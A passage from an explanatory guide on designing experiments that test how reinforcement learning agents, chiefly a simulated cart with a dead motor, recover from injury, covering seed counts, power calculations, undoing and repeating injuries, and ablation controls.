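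An experiment still needs enough episodes to measure each agent properly. Verma's trained search agent answered 66.7 percent of about 36 trivia questions correctly, but only 55.6 percent when the test was expanded to 500. The larger test measured that agent better but gave no information about what another training run would produce.

Recent studies use different units for different claims. *Why2Speak* (2026) bases its ordinary confidence intervals on test examples but uses independent training runs when comparing training objectives. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) likewise never counts prompts or sampled answers as separate training runs. It also distinguishes retraining with a new seed from resuming a half-trained model with new random choices. Resuming shows how much the later choices matter but leaves out differences that arose earlier.

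An experimenter using a large language model that somebody else trained has only one model and can't vary the training seed. Tasks or saved starting states can then be the unit, provided the claim is about that model alone. Several attempts at one task still count as one task. A claim about language models in general needs several models.

### How many seeds to train

For a comparison of two independent groups, the number of seeds needed in each is approximately:

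n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the lasting loss and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With s = 12 and Δ = 10:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 144 / 100 = 22.6

That means about 23 carts per version, or about 24 by a more exact calculation. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 91 carts per version, and detecting a 20-point difference would take six or seven. The 20 carts in the example were enough because the difference was nearly three times the target.

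Pairing can reduce the number of carts needed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 shared training seeds and averages the 50 differences between versions with the same seed. If the lasting losses of paired carts have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs only about 12 pairs. But pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one version is also good for the other. That is likely when the experimenter copies one trained cart and freezes the memory in one copy. Carts trained separately with different networks may have almost nothing in common except their seed number.

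The formula also needs a value for s, and a small pilot gives only a rough one. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. If its standard deviation is 12, the true value could plausibly be from 8 to 22, which means 11 to 76 carts per version. Planning for a value above the pilot's is safer.

Rare failures are another reason to train more agents. In one experiment by Patterson and colleagues, about 5 percent of agents performed very badly. A set of ten runs would include none of these agents 60 percent of the time, which would make the method look better and more consistent than it is. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation, and 30 were enough to estimate the average.

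*CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning, seems to accept fewer seeds. Its 95 percent interval was, on average, plus or minus 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On most tasks, adding more seeds helped little. But it also cautions that results on a task can look settled with few seeds when they aren't. Krishnamachari's rule of thumb is at least ten seeds, and 30 is comfortable. For injury experiments, where a few agents may never recover, 20 to 30 seeds seems sensible unless the expected effect is very large.

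### Undo the injury

Once the cart's performance has settled at its new level, the experimenter can repair the motor without any signal to the cart. A cart that was merely robust should return to normal almost at once, but one that had learned to steer against the pull may briefly do badly because it is still correcting for a pull that is gone.

In simulation, the experimenter can also exchange the memory's contents. Suppose these are the scores just after each change, before the memory has had time to update:

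| | Motor dead | Motor repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from before the injury | 30 | 95 |
| Memory from after the recovery | 75 | 60 |

Each memory works best with the body it formed on. The drop from 75 to 30 shows that the recovery depended on the memory's contents, and the drop from 95 to 60 shows that those contents were specific to the damage. A general improvement in driving would have raised the score in both columns.

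An agent that copes smoothly when the injury is undone may still have adapted to it, since it may have settled on connections that work both with and without the injury, as the small light-seeking agent did.

The repair has to restore the original setting exactly. The agent that Wang and Qi tested returned to its old behaviour only with a saved copy of its instructions. For the cart, reloading the motor's original setting is better than adding a second fault meant to cancel the first. The repaired cart should be compared with an undamaged cart in the same place and with the same battery charge, because the repair does not return the cart to where it would have been without the damage.

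### Repeat the injury

If the motor fails again later, faster recovery suggests that the cart has kept something from the first time. But it has also had more driving time and more experience of faults in general. Separating these takes three groups with the same total driving time (the times are again invented):

| Earlier in the run | Later in the run | Time to half recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | Dead left motor | 40 seconds |
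| Faulty heading sensor | Dead left motor | 38 seconds |
| Dead left motor | Dead left motor | 15 seconds |

Here the cart has kept something specific to the dead motor. If the group with the faulty sensor had also taken 15 seconds, experience of any fault would have been enough to produce that time. The experimenter should publish the whole curves as well as the times, because a smaller second drop can also change the time to half recovery. After many repetitions, the drop may vanish completely, which means the cart is now robust to the fault and no longer has to adapt to it.

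The agent has to retain what it learned from the first injury until the second. The corrector by Jayasinghe and colleagues resets its record of the lowest reward between runs, so a fair test of it would repeat the injury within a single run. A recurrent memory that covers only a few seconds can't retain what the agent learned through ten minutes of normal driving. An agent with such a memory may adapt well each time and still show no benefit from repetition.

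### What each claim requires

A result can support a modest claim about recovery without supporting a stronger one.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The agent withstands the injury | Its plateau is within a preset margin of its sham score |
| Its behaviour changes afterwards | It acts differently in matched situations, by more than two sham runs differ |
| The change depends on evidence gathered after the injury | The change disappears if the relevant part is frozen at the injury or receives another run's data |
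| The recovery depends on the feature | The difference in differences is above zero over its whole interval, and the injured agent scores higher than the injured control |
| The recovery extends to new kinds of injury | The result holds for several kinds that played no part in training or tuning |

An agent can meet the requirements for a later claim without meeting those for an earlier one. The cart ends 20 points below normal after losing its motor, so it does not withstand the loss, but it meets the requirements for crediting the memory. An agent can also depend on a feature without using new evidence, if the feature made it more robust during training. Crediting a feature with *adaptive* recovery therefore requires the evidence for both the third and fourth rows.

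For the second row, the experimenter can give the agent the same observation after a healthy history and after an injured one, as in the test suggested for the floating platform.

For the broadest claim, that the memory helps with any injury, the kind of injury is also a unit of sampling, and running more seeds cannot make up for testing too few kinds. Cao and colleagues estimated that the programs' checks missed 50 percent of failures in the game Kangaroo, but the interval ran from 8 to 100 percent when they allowed for the small number of programs and rule changes. If the memory helped with all five new kinds of injury in a test, the exact 95 percent interval for the share of kinds it helps with would start at 48 percent, even if those five were a random sample of all kinds. They are never a random sample, because somebody had to think of them. It is best to name the kinds tested and leave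 "any injury" out of the conclusion.

### Removing a feature changes something else too

A critic can object that no control differs from the full agent in only one feature. Training an agent without a part and disabling that part after training both affect the rest of the agent, as with the self-model of Phua's grid agents. The cart's poorer recovery might therefore come from this side effect rather than from the missing memory.

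The objection is correct, and matching parameters does not answer it. Sham runs address part of it, because a side effect that lowers scores by the same number of points in healthy and injured carts cancels in the difference in differences. They do not rule out a side effect that lowers scores only, or mainly, after an injury.

The best reply to a critic who blames side effects is to remove the feature in several ways that have different side effects. Training without memory lets the network compensate but changes its habits. Freezing the memory at the injury keeps the habits but leaves the network with outdated information. Filling the memory with another run's data keeps it active and its contents realistic, but they may mislead the network. If the cart settles at 45, 47 and 46 in the three cases, the missing evidence about the dead motor is a simpler explanation than side effects, which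 would have to be almost the same size in all three cases by coincidence or come from something the three methods share.

To strengthen the reply, the experimenter can restore the frozen memory partway through the injured run and see whether recovery begins then. They can also vary the amount of the feature, for instance by letting the memory cover half a second, one second or two. If recovery improves steadily as the memory gets longer, it is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar input.

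None of this shows that every possible cart needs a memory to recover. Krishnamachari cautions that a clean result from removing one component does not show that the components are independent, or that the component would help elsewhere. Finding no effect can also mislead. If the cart also had connections that kept changing, either feature might be enough to compensate for the dead motor. Removing only the memory would then make no difference, even if the cart normally relied on it. Experimenters can detect this only by also testing a version with neither feature, so an agent with two candidate features needs four versions: with both, with each one alone, and with neither.
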